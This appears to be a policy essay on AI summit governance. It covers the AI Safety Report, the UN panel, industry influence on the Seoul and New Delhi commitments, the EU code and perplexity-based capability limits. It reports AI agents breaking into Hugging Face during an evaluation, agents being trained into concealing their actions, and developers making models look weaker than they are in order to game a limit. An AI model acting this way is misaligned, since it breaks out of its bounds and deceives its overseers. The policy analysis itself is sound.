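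The rule on contributors' interests lacks detail. The 2024 principles require reports to be "transparent about the sources used and the interests of those contributing to outputs", but include no disclosure form and no rule about when contributors should step back. The 2026 edition lists an affiliation beside most contributors' names. This shows where they work, but not who funds their laboratory or what shares they own. The edition is more transparent about sources, marking references to companies' own papers, such as those for Claude and GPT-5, with an asterisk so readers can see when a passage relies on them.

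### Present-day and catastrophic risks in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm comes about, which puts present-day harms and catastrophic risks under the same headings.

| Category | Already happening | Less certain, possibly severe |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams, blackmail, intimate images made without consent, AI-assisted cyberattacks | Help with biological or chemical weapons |
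| Malfunctions | Invented facts, faulty code, misleading advice | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Signs of lower demand for early-career workers in some jobs, such as writing | Automation that cuts employment and wages widely |

A host who builds an agenda from these categories would find it hard to cover only one class of harm. But the edition is narrower than its predecessor, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio explains in the foreword that rigorous analysis is especially valuable for risks at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other work, including the UN panel's. As with Britain's exclusions at Bletchley, the second reason holds only if another body covers the omitted subjects. The UN panel's preliminary report has chapters on human rights and environmental effects, though critics find its treatment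 of existing harms thin.

An annual report also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and states that current systems lack the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. The Hugging Face break-in happened five months after that edition was published.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN panel has a wider remit, covering AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, but excluding military AI. The UN General Assembly resolution that created it, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), directs it to summarise existing research without prescribing policy. The resolution gives it no power to demand data from companies, so it depends on what they and outside researchers publish or volunteer.

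An open call for panel members drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and the Secretary-General proposed 40 people. The General Assembly appointed all 40 to three-year terms in February 2026, in a vote that was recorded at the United States' request. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated.

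The panel has 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regional groups. Eight members come from African countries. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and China, Germany and the United States each have two. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

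Bengio has therefore led both bodies. Two senior advisers to the Safety Report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel. This overlap should help the two bodies avoid duplicating work. It also means that when both reports reach the same conclusion, delegates have weaker confirmation of it than two unconnected groups would have provided.

Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep disclosing them after appointment. They also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it sets no rule for when a member must step back.

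The panel produced its preliminary report in about three months, in time for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance in July. In September it issued a short brief on the Hugging Face break-in, described in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that the conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it said that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents.

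The two bodies define loss of control differently, which could confuse negotiators. The Safety Report uses the term only for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The UN brief also includes cases where people cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Negotiators who use the phrase in a declaration should specify which definition they mean, because an incident that people eventually stopped could meet the UN definition but not the Safety Report's.

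### Government approval or editorial independence

The older model for such work is the IPCC, which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | A British minister appoints the chair, who picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes members; the General Assembly appoints them | Governments elect a bureau, which selects authors, mostly from official nominees |
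| Who pays | The British government | The UN, with help from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Mainly governments, through voluntary contributions |
| Who may edit | The writers and chair; reviewers only comment | The members; the UN does not review or approve findings | Authors write the full report; governments approve its summary line by line |
| What contributors must disclose | Their "interests", in no set form | All conflicts of interest, to the UN | Individual interests, in confidence, to a standing committee |
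| Time per report | About a year | A year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years |

Line-by-line approval makes it harder for governments to disown the findings, because their own delegations accepted each sentence. But it also lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014 they took figures that grouped countries' emissions by income out of an IPCC summary, although the figures stayed in the full report. Approval is also slow, and climate politics has made it harder, as Tony Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. He recalls that those countries wanted governments to have some link to the AI panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

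Editorial independence has the opposite weakness, in that governments have little reason to feel bound by an independent report. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report that "safety and security remain critical priorities", but the declaration that governments endorsed at the New Delhi summit the same month does not contain the word "safety". The United States has even less reason to feel bound. The interim edition of 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, listed a nominee from the US Commerce Department on the advisory panel, but the 2026 list has no American nominee.

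Approval might not have changed the New Delhi declaration. Governments unwilling to mention risk there could also have cut it from an approved summary, leaving negotiators with a weaker scientific text to cite. Seven years is also much too long when AI can make an annual report out of date within months.

A better compromise for a summit would be to leave the report to its authors and ask governments to respond to it. The authors should choose the ten most important findings, because a host's selection could be biased. Before drafting starts, the host could invite each government to accept, dispute or decline to comment on each finding, with reasons. A government could still ignore a finding, but only openly, and no single objection could delete a sentence from the report.

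The UN panel's independence is also limited. Governments cannot edit its findings, but the General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference at the session that begins in September 2027. Members who want the panel to survive may keep that possibility in mind when they write about powerful states.

### Industry ties and declarations of interest

Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. He doubts that the panel can shield its experts from those companies' influence, and notes that some of the companies face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff. The cap on affiliations limits any one company but not the industry, because twenty companies with two members each would satisfy it. But four people out of 40 can't outvote the rest, and they may know more than their colleagues about how developers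 test models.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the public can't see the members' declarations or how much each donor gave. The General Assembly wanted voluntary contributions "made public in the interest of full transparency", and a list of donors without amounts barely meets that standard. Tucker and colleagues stress that the gaps are not evidence of capture. Their own article shows how disclosure helps readers, since it states that Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended the panel and that the site publishing the article has received money from the Omidyar Network.

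The UN replies that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, and that the secretariat does not direct their scientific work. Staff from the UN's university help with drafting and answer to the panel on content. But Tucker and colleagues also want a firewall between the panel and its secretariat, because the UN's digital technology office, which coordinates the secretariat, has its own policy agenda. Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to entrust the secretariat to that office.

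In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties are a reason to publish declarations of interest, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding. The panel's brief on the break-in, published four days before the article, was unfavorable to OpenAI. It concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and that current training methods can lead agents to conceal their actions.

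*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) raises questions about the several roles held by Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report. Kahl notes that Bengio joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for a project he leads. A minister told the House of Lords that the board plays no part in choosing grants, but did not answer a question about its members' declarations. The government also prepared a conflict assessment for the Mila contract. When asked to publish the assessment or a summary, the government replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed. Kahl addresses his questions to the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. Nothing he cites shows that the grant affected the report, and a published summary of the checks would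 probably resolve most of the doubt.

Other scientific bodies offer several models for managing conflicts of interest. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and that the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps its declaration forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to combine published declarations with a committee and rules on when members should step back.

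Stepping back need not mean leaving. Imagine a panel member whose employer makes a model that features in the chapter on cyberattacks. She could explain the company's tests and correct errors in written comments that everyone can read, while someone else drafts the passage and she takes no part in approving it. She could still work on the chapter about education. (Conflicts among the officials who draft a declaration need their own rules.)

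Researchers can have a stake in a report's conclusions even without industry money. A researcher whose grants depend on concern about loss of control benefits when a report stresses that risk, and a specialist in algorithmic bias benefits when it stresses bias. Excluding both groups would leave few people who know the subject. A chair can instead assign them to the same chapter and record where they disagree.

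### Whose evidence, and which harms

Tucker and colleagues also criticise the UN panel's choice of subjects. They think the preliminary report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and gives much less attention to the harms of existing systems, which matches the research interests of some prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but want the panel to explain how it ranked its topics.

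This criticism is only partly convincing. The executive summary begins its account of risk with child sexual abuse material, deepfake sexual violence and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs, and only then turns to catastrophic outcomes. The panel says it focused on some of the most pressing issues and did not try to cover everything. But it doesn't explain how it decided which were most pressing, so a reader who suspects bias can't check.

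*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) also criticises the panel's view of AI for leaving out people, though it praises a line in the report that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. If negotiators write a declaration that describes AI as something that "perceives, learns and acts", as the panel's definition roughly does, they may forget to name the company that has to fix the problem.

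The panel's reliance on developers' evidence is harder to defend. The panel warns that many safety assessments come from the developers themselves, yet Tucker and colleagues find that its own claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* gives an example. The report's box on dangerous cyber capabilities draws its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model from two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla. Mozilla had first-hand knowledge because it was describing work on its own browser, but it was also a partner in Anthropic's security programme.

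Sometimes a panel has no better source than the company itself, because few outsiders can use a new model before its release. Leaving out the company's claim would deprive governments of a possible warning, but repeating it without comment would give it the UN's authority. The panel could adopt the Safety Report's asterisks and add a sentence on whether anyone outside the company had reproduced the result. Delegates would then know which findings they could base a commitment on and which they should first ask the company to let someone else test.

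## Writing the declaration and the company commitments

An official writing the first draft of a declaration usually works from last year's text, notes from working groups, and papers that companies, think tanks and other governments have sent her. Some of their sentences will stay in because they are good, and others because she had only two weeks to write the draft.

Company commitments differ from the declaration because companies can refuse to sign them, which gives companies a say over every line no matter who drafts it. Knowing who drafted a commitment is therefore less useful than knowing what it requires companies to do that they were not already doing.

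### From first draft to endorsement

| Stage | Who has the text | How a company can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Working groups and consultations | Nobody yet | It submits a ready-made proposal |
| First draft | The host's officials | It lends them staff, or they borrow its vocabulary |
| Circulation among governments | Sherpas and ministries | It lobbies any capital that has received the draft |
| Near-final text | The same people | It asks one government to hold out over a phrase |
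| Publication | Everyone | It can praise or criticise, but the text is fixed |

Borrowed vocabulary is the hardest of these to notice. According to Singh and colleagues, the New Delhi declaration refers to "industry-led voluntary measures" on security. Anyone who copies that phrase into a later draft also accepts that industry leads and that the measures are not binding. The phrase may have come from a company, the American delegation or an Indian official who believed in it, and the declaration doesn't show which.

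Company staff on loan to governments pose a similar problem. When a company lends an engineer to a ministry, and perhaps keeps paying her, the ministry gains expertise it could not otherwise afford. She may draft in good faith and still treat her employer's internal policy as the normal way to do things. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the New Delhi declaration lists its drafters, so readers can't tell whether any were on loan.

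Informal consultation is easiest while the draft is unpublished. EU governments had a nearly final text of the New Delhi declaration on 10 February. Ten days later, Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, reported that few details were available. The declaration was published late on Saturday 21 February, after the summit had closed, according to Nolan. A rights group without a contact in a government ministry could not have seen the text in time to object to its wording.

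The visible meetings probably mattered less. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the week, reports that the Indian prime minister chaired a roundtable with chief executives on 19 February. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian research centre, complains that civil society and unions had no equivalent platform. The complaint is fair as a point about status, but the roundtable came too late to change the declaration.

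### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a public database of AI policy documents, has eight numbered clauses.

| Clause | What a signatory promises | Who judges whether it has done enough |
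|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | The company, which should consider outside tests "as appropriate" |
| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them and watch for breaches | The company, with input from "trusted actors" |
| III | To explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | The company |
| IV | To set out what it will do at a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model | The company, by its own estimate of the remaining risk |
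| V | To keep investing in all this and take account of new standards | The company |
| VI | To follow clauses I to V and assign people and resources to them | The company |
| VII | To report publicly, unless that would raise risk or reveal too much commercial information | The company, which weighs secrecy against the benefit to society |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in its assessments, "if at all" | Readers, though a company may answer "not at all" |

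The strongest promise is in Clause IV, where companies commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot bring a risk below its threshold. Few industries have publicly promised to abandon a product on those terms.

The strength of that promise depends on clause II, under which each company sets its own thresholds. Two developers could have models that perform identically in a test on making pathogens, each able to talk a biology student through most of the steps. If the first developer has set its threshold at "significant help to a novice", it must add safeguards or stop. If the second has set its threshold at "a novice succeeds without any expert", it can release its model immediately and still keep the commitment.

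Clause II limits this freedom a little. A company must explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The thresholds should fit international agreements that its home government has joined, and, according to a note at the end, it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. A critic could use these requirements to show that the second developer's threshold is unusually lax, but the text would not oblige the developer to change it.

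A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For the signatory G42 that is the United Arab Emirates, and for Zhipu it is China. Other governments have no role under the text, even if millions of their citizens use the model. Home governments give input only "as appropriate", a phrase that appears four times in the eight clauses.

The publication deadline is the only date in the document. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. This flexibility is sensible because a test can become useless within months, but it lets a company loosen a threshold shortly before a model would cross it.

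Letting companies set their own thresholds was defensible in May 2024, because no government had thresholds to offer and waiting for them could have meant no frameworks at all. Governments did not treat the arrangement as final. The day after the companies signed, ministers agreed to develop *shared* thresholds for severe risks, as the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The company text did not mention this plan, so no signatory had promised to adopt the shared thresholds once they existed, though adding that promise would have taken only one more sentence.

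### Where the Seoul text came from

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, but the text does not name its author. The summary on the official UK government page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), says only that AI organisations "agree to" them. AGORA labels the document as proposed by a private company, but that label is a cataloguing category in a summary that a second editor has not yet checked. It is not proof that companies wrote the text.

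Before the numbered clauses, signatories affirm eight "current best practices", from testing by mock attackers to labelling AI-generated images. These follow the eight pledges that the White House obtained from American companies in 2023, in the same order and often in the same words. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists the first seven companies to make those pledges. All seven also signed in Seoul, so the paragraph added almost nothing to what they had already promised.

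The American version names societal risks among the things that mock attackers should look for, while the Seoul version mentions only "severe and novel threats". The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for a second group of companies, also describes the pledges as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". Companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The Seoul text has no similar statement that its commitments are a step toward law.

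The idea behind the threshold clauses predates the Seoul summit. In September 2023 the evaluation group now called METR argued that developers should state in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous to handle with existing safeguards. Anthropic published a policy of this kind the same month. OpenAI followed in December with a policy of deploying only models whose risk it scored as "medium" or lower after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the summit.

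The British government's paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published just before Bletchley, also suggested that developers define risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each one and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. So clauses II to IV resemble both existing company policies and this paper, which drew on what companies and METR were doing.

At least three of the 16 signatories could therefore meet the central demand largely with documents they already had, while others, such as Samsung and G42, had to write a policy from scratch. Companies clearly supplied much of the substance, so Seoul is a case of industry drafting regardless of who wrote the text. Whether it was also capture depends on what the public lost. The government's own paper, the best published baseline, had also left thresholds to developers, so there is no sign that officials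 gave up a stronger position. Earlier drafts, if released, could change that conclusion.

### The New Delhi pledges

The 13 companies that signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments made two promises. The first, on usage data, is meant to "generate evidence that supports policymaking" on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'*. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, describes the output as "statistical insights" from anonymised data. The Asia Group says the deadline is the next summit and expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) describes that framework as a voluntary way for organisations to disclose how they govern AI and manage its risks. The framework was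 under revision in March. Because it focuses on risk management, a new section for statistics on who uses chatbots at work would help.

The second promise, on testing in underrepresented languages and cultures, leaves signatories "flexibility in choice of tools and evaluation methodologies", as Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* notes. A company could test its model in only two languages and still claim to have met the commitment.

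Accounts of the drafting give little detail. CPPR states that the Indian government drew up the commitments, but gives no source. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), the IT minister said the companies had "come together to make" them. Both could be true if officials wrote a text and companies negotiated it.

Both clauses closely suited at least one signatory, Anthropic. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026) records a speech shortly before the announcement in which the company's head said that it already published "statistical insights" into AI's effect on jobs and was working with two partner organisations on tests in India's regional languages. Amodei knew about the pledge when he spoke and may have taken the phrase "statistical insights" from it, so the shared wording doesn't show that Anthropic influenced the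 text. The practice of publishing usage data does seem to predate the pledge. Anthropic has published a brief on India that uses about a million conversations from November 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use in September 2025.

Others had wanted the same things. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* presents the emphasis on usage data as reflecting the organisation's own recommendations. Its partners include both AI developers and civil society groups, so any influence it may have had would be hard to attribute to either group alone.

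In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) credit the language clause to "years of research and advocacy" by language-technology experts, academics and civil society. They are advocates describing a success for their own cause, and they don't identify a meeting or draft where this work influenced the clause. Still, their account is plausible. Researchers had long documented that models work worse outside English, the host had an obvious interest in Indian languages, and companies wanted Indian customers. With so many groups supporting it, the clause might have been included even without any one of them.

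Bhatia and colleagues also want published results, local experts who help design the tests, and evaluators who are independent of the companies. The clause includes none of these, and the pledge leaves them to the signatories. They argue that translation alone is not enough. A health test written for the West and translated into an Indian language may barely mention tuberculosis, which is common in India, so a model could pass and still mislead patients.

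The two clauses don't seem to harm anyone. The stronger complaint is about the subjects they leave out, because a pledge can serve its signatories through its choice of topic even if every sentence in it is good. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome. Perrigo also found no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on risk.

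The usage clause has a subtler version of this problem, because each company also chooses what to count. Conversation logs can show that accountants ask a chatbot about spreadsheets, but not that an employer then hired fewer accountants. A company could publish honest figures on popular uses without addressing the question that worries labour ministries most. A better clause would let those ministries submit the questions.

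### A better-documented case: the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers many of the same topics as the Seoul text, and outsiders know far more about how it was written. Developers also had more reason to fight over the code because it is linked to the binding AI Act.

The European Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to write the code, rather than using its own officials. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on the most serious, or "systemic", risks. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Nearly a thousand people registered to take part, including developers, other businesses, researchers, rights holders and civil society groups. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, took written comments on each, and released the final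 text in July 2025, about two months late.

The Commission also invited the developers that would have to follow the code to separate workshops with the chairs, and promised the other participants minutes of them. This was partly justified, since only developers could say whether a testing requirement was workable. But Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that the workshops gave large companies a structural advantage, while civil society mostly had crowded online meetings and short deadlines.

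The code's public drafts show how one protection changed. The early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they could consider. The final code requires every developer to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they decide for themselves whether their model poses them.

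Birhane and colleagues describe this history as dilution "at each stage until protections for human rights were made optional". Protections against discrimination did weaken, and the change suited developers, who would have found such a duty costly. But the chairs may have had a legal reason for it. The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas much simpler software can also discriminate. The Act also covers biased hiring and lending tools in a separate part. The drafts don't settle which explanation is right, but they allow us to say much more about this change than anyone can about a change to the Seoul text.

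Companies had the opposite complaint. In July 2025, dozens of European chief executives asked the Commission to postpone key parts of the Act. Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. These complaints suggest that the companies had not got everything they wanted, but complaints from both sides don't prove that a text is balanced, because one side may be wrong.

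The process had two weaknesses. The last public draft appeared four months before the final text, so outsiders could not follow the closing negotiations. The final code also still lets developers define their own levels of systemic risk, much as in Seoul. Self-set thresholds are less worrying here because developers must give the Commission their framework and justify their decisions to it, and the Commission can enforce the Act behind the code.

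### Company proposals from late 2026

In November 2026, companies began to offer ready-made proposals that the Geneva summit could adopt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei outlined legislation for frontier developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

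David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because Amodei runs one of the companies that the law would cover, and large developers can absorb the cost of resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer can. But the duties fall on frontier developers like his, and it would be strange for a company seeking only protection from rivals to want a government veto over training. The waiting period's effect on competition is unclear. It would slow the leader first, but a rival that reached the same level would also have to wait, which could preserve the leader's position.

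The charge can't be settled until there is a bill. The main details to check would then be which companies count as frontier developers, who chooses the evaluators, and who decides whether a model is "much stronger" than the last. If the developers made those choices, Sacks would have a much better case.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

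Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each piece that actually came next. Over *N* pieces, the perplexity is

exp( −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ), with *n* = *N*.

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four options. A perfect predictor scores 1. Perplexity is attractive for an agreement because it takes little compute to measure, produces a single number, and has fallen steadily as models have improved.

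Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This training, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can make it far better at breaking into computers or running experiments without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay under the limit while its models grew more dangerous.

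A developer can game a limit based on perplexity by making its model look worse than it is. Suppose the model gives the right word a probability of 90%, for a perplexity of about 1.1. If the developer flattens the probabilities so that the right word gets 50%, the perplexity rises to 2. The model still ranks the right word first and is as capable as before. A tester could detect this trick with access to the underlying model, but not from the company's reported figures alone.

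A measure can also favour whoever proposes it, even if nobody cheats. A limit on perplexity would constrain a developer whose recent gains came from reinforcement learning less than one whose gains came from better text prediction. A limit on computing power would favour developers that train efficiently. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's 2025 law on frontier AI begins to apply. A cap at that level would not restrict most of those models.

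None of this shows that OpenAI picked perplexity for its own benefit. Showing that would require figures for every leading developer's models on the same passages. Kaplan's objections also come from a competitor with its own interests. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a summit host can ask a public testing institute to choose several measures, keep the test passages secret and run the tests itself, so that no developer benefits from having suggested a measure.

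### Guards for the drafting stage

The EU process suggests that several modest rules work better together than one strict one.

| Guard | How a summit could apply it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Government or independent drafters | Officials or academics hold the text, and companies answer their questions in writing | Drafters who have absorbed industry's assumptions |
| Published drafts | One draft three months before the summit and another a month before | Deals in the final weeks |
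| Meeting log | The host lists every contact with a company or campaign group about the text, including calls | Conversations that officials "forget", and lobbying in other capitals |
| Open comment | Four weeks for each draft, with a short reply to the main points | People without the time or language skills to comment |
| Conflict-of-interest rule | Drafters declare jobs, shares and grants, and step back from clauses that affect them | Sincere loyalty to a former employer |

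Diplomats may object that governments can't bargain in public, since a minister who has defended a phrase on television will find it hard to drop. The host can address this by publishing the wording without showing which government asked for what until after the summit. Nothing in the draft that EU governments received before the New Delhi summit looks too sensitive to publish.

Open comment creates a risk that companies may overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues looked for this in American AI policy and found little support for the idea that companies gain control of policy this way through public comments alone. The study covers only written comments, so it doesn't rule out companies overwhelming officials in private.

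Comment periods favour people who know how to write for officials. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former staff of the US environmental regulator, who valued data and technical recommendations most. They also cite research finding that mass campaigns of near-identical letters had little measurable effect on final rules. A union would therefore do better to send one page on what happened when a warehouse introduced an automated scheduler than to collect ten thousand signatures. A host could help by asking specific questions, such as whether a 30-day testing period is long enough.

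### Lessons from the tobacco treaty

Some critics would keep companies out of the drafting altogether. The main precedent is the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which has been in force since 2005 and has more than 180 parties. Its Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry".

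Under guidelines that the parties adopted in 2008 to put this into practice, officials should meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, and make those meetings transparent. Governments should refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with tobacco companies, and reject policies that the industry drafted or helped to draft. Applied to AI, these rules would have prohibited both the Seoul and the New Delhi commitments.

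The guidelines assume a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry's interests and public health. That is hard to dispute for cigarettes, which kill many of the people who use them as intended, but it fits AI badly. A model can help a doctor as well as a fraudster, governments want their citizens to benefit from AI, and a developer has some interest in avoiding a disaster that would bring lawsuits and bans. Health officials can also study what smoke does to lungs without a tobacco company's help, whereas AI testers often need a developer's help to examine an unreleased model.

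The comparison with tobacco is closer on narrower points. Tobacco companies funded research that created doubt and used voluntary codes to delay laws. AI companies also fund much of the research on their own products, and have offered pledges while legislators were considering rules. A summit can borrow the guidelines' rules on transparency and officials' conflicts of interest without accepting that every contact with industry is harmful. It could also adopt a softer version of the ban on industry texts, letting companies submit wording if the host publishes it with the company's name and a public official drafts the clause from scratch.

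Even in the tobacco treaty, Article 5.3 has not kept the industry away. Each government applies it under its own law, and some governments own tobacco companies. Several countries that are investing in national AI developers would face the same conflict of interest under a similar rule for AI.

### Rewriting a Seoul clause

Clause II shows how much a few specific words could change. In the original, each company sets its thresholds, takes advice as appropriate and checks itself. A version for companies to sign in Geneva in June 2027 might read:

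> By 31 December 2027, a panel appointed by the participating governments' testing institutes will publish a threshold for each severe risk in the annex, stated as a result on a named test. Each signatory will adopt that threshold or a stricter one. At least 30 days before it releases a frontier model or uses one widely inside the company, the signatory will give an institute enough access to run the tests. The institute will publish its finding within those 30 days. If the model crosses a threshold, the signatory will hold it back until the institute confirms in writing that safeguards have reduced the risk below the threshold.

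The panel now decides, the dates are fixed and an institute checks. Panel members would need to declare their interests, and nobody who works for, owns shares in or recently received a grant from a signatory should vote on a threshold. The text includes the words "inside the company" because AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, which a rule that covered only public release would not have addressed.

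The clause would cover the harms listed in the annex. If the annex listed only weapons and loss of control, the host would repeat the choice made at Bletchley. The annex could also include, for example, a model's tendency to produce sexual images of children, a present-day harm that testers can measure before release. Harms that depend on how an employer or a welfare office uses a model would need a separate clause addressed to those users.

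If an institute could not finish the tests in 30 days, the clause could let the company proceed, provided it announced that no outsider had finished checking the model. This is a loophole, but without it a slow or hostile institute could block a product indefinitely. For dangerous subjects such as pathogens, the panel could publish the level of risk and keep the test questions secret.

Companies might also refuse to sign, and a host that needs their signatures by the opening day has little leverage. A weaker version would let each company keep its own threshold but require it to send that threshold to the panel by 30 September 2027. The panel would publish an opinion within 60 days on whether the threshold was too lax, and the company would then have 30 days to change it or explain publicly why it would not. The second developer in the pathogen example could still keep its permissive threshold,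 but it would have to answer a named expert body's objections in public before the end of the year.

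## Keeping rivalry between states from setting the terms

A delegate who proposes a compulsory 30-day test before release will soon hear the objection that companies in a rival country may not wait 30 days, so domestic companies shouldn't have to either. Arguments from rivalry like this one can change a summit well before anyone debates specific clauses.

Rivalry first affects whom the host invites. A host looks weak if it invites ministers from a country that its voters or allies see as a rival. But if it leaves them out, a summit statement on dangerous models may lack the consent of a government whose companies build them.

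The Cold War framing also moves subjects into closed meetings. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews academic and policy writing on the comparison and describes how it turns AI into a security matter. Some secrecy is justified, since nobody should publish a test that could also serve as instructions for making a pathogen. But when officials treat a subject as secret, rights groups and small delegations usually lose their place in the discussion, and ministers may hear only from people whose job is to assess threats from the rival state.

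Finally, rivalry changes how a minister sees a concession. A minister who accepts a limit on aircraft noise can present it at home as a success for people living near the airport. If she believes her country is in a race on AI, she will see any limit on AI as lost time and will have to justify accepting it.

### The argument against "race" talk

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished talk of an AI race from an actual race. They argued that the talk is risky even if nobody is racing, because frightened governments share less and may start the race they fear. An actual race would reward cutting corners on safety and governance, and make conflict more likely. They asked researchers to respond to these risks and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure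 how much the rhetoric changes what governments do.

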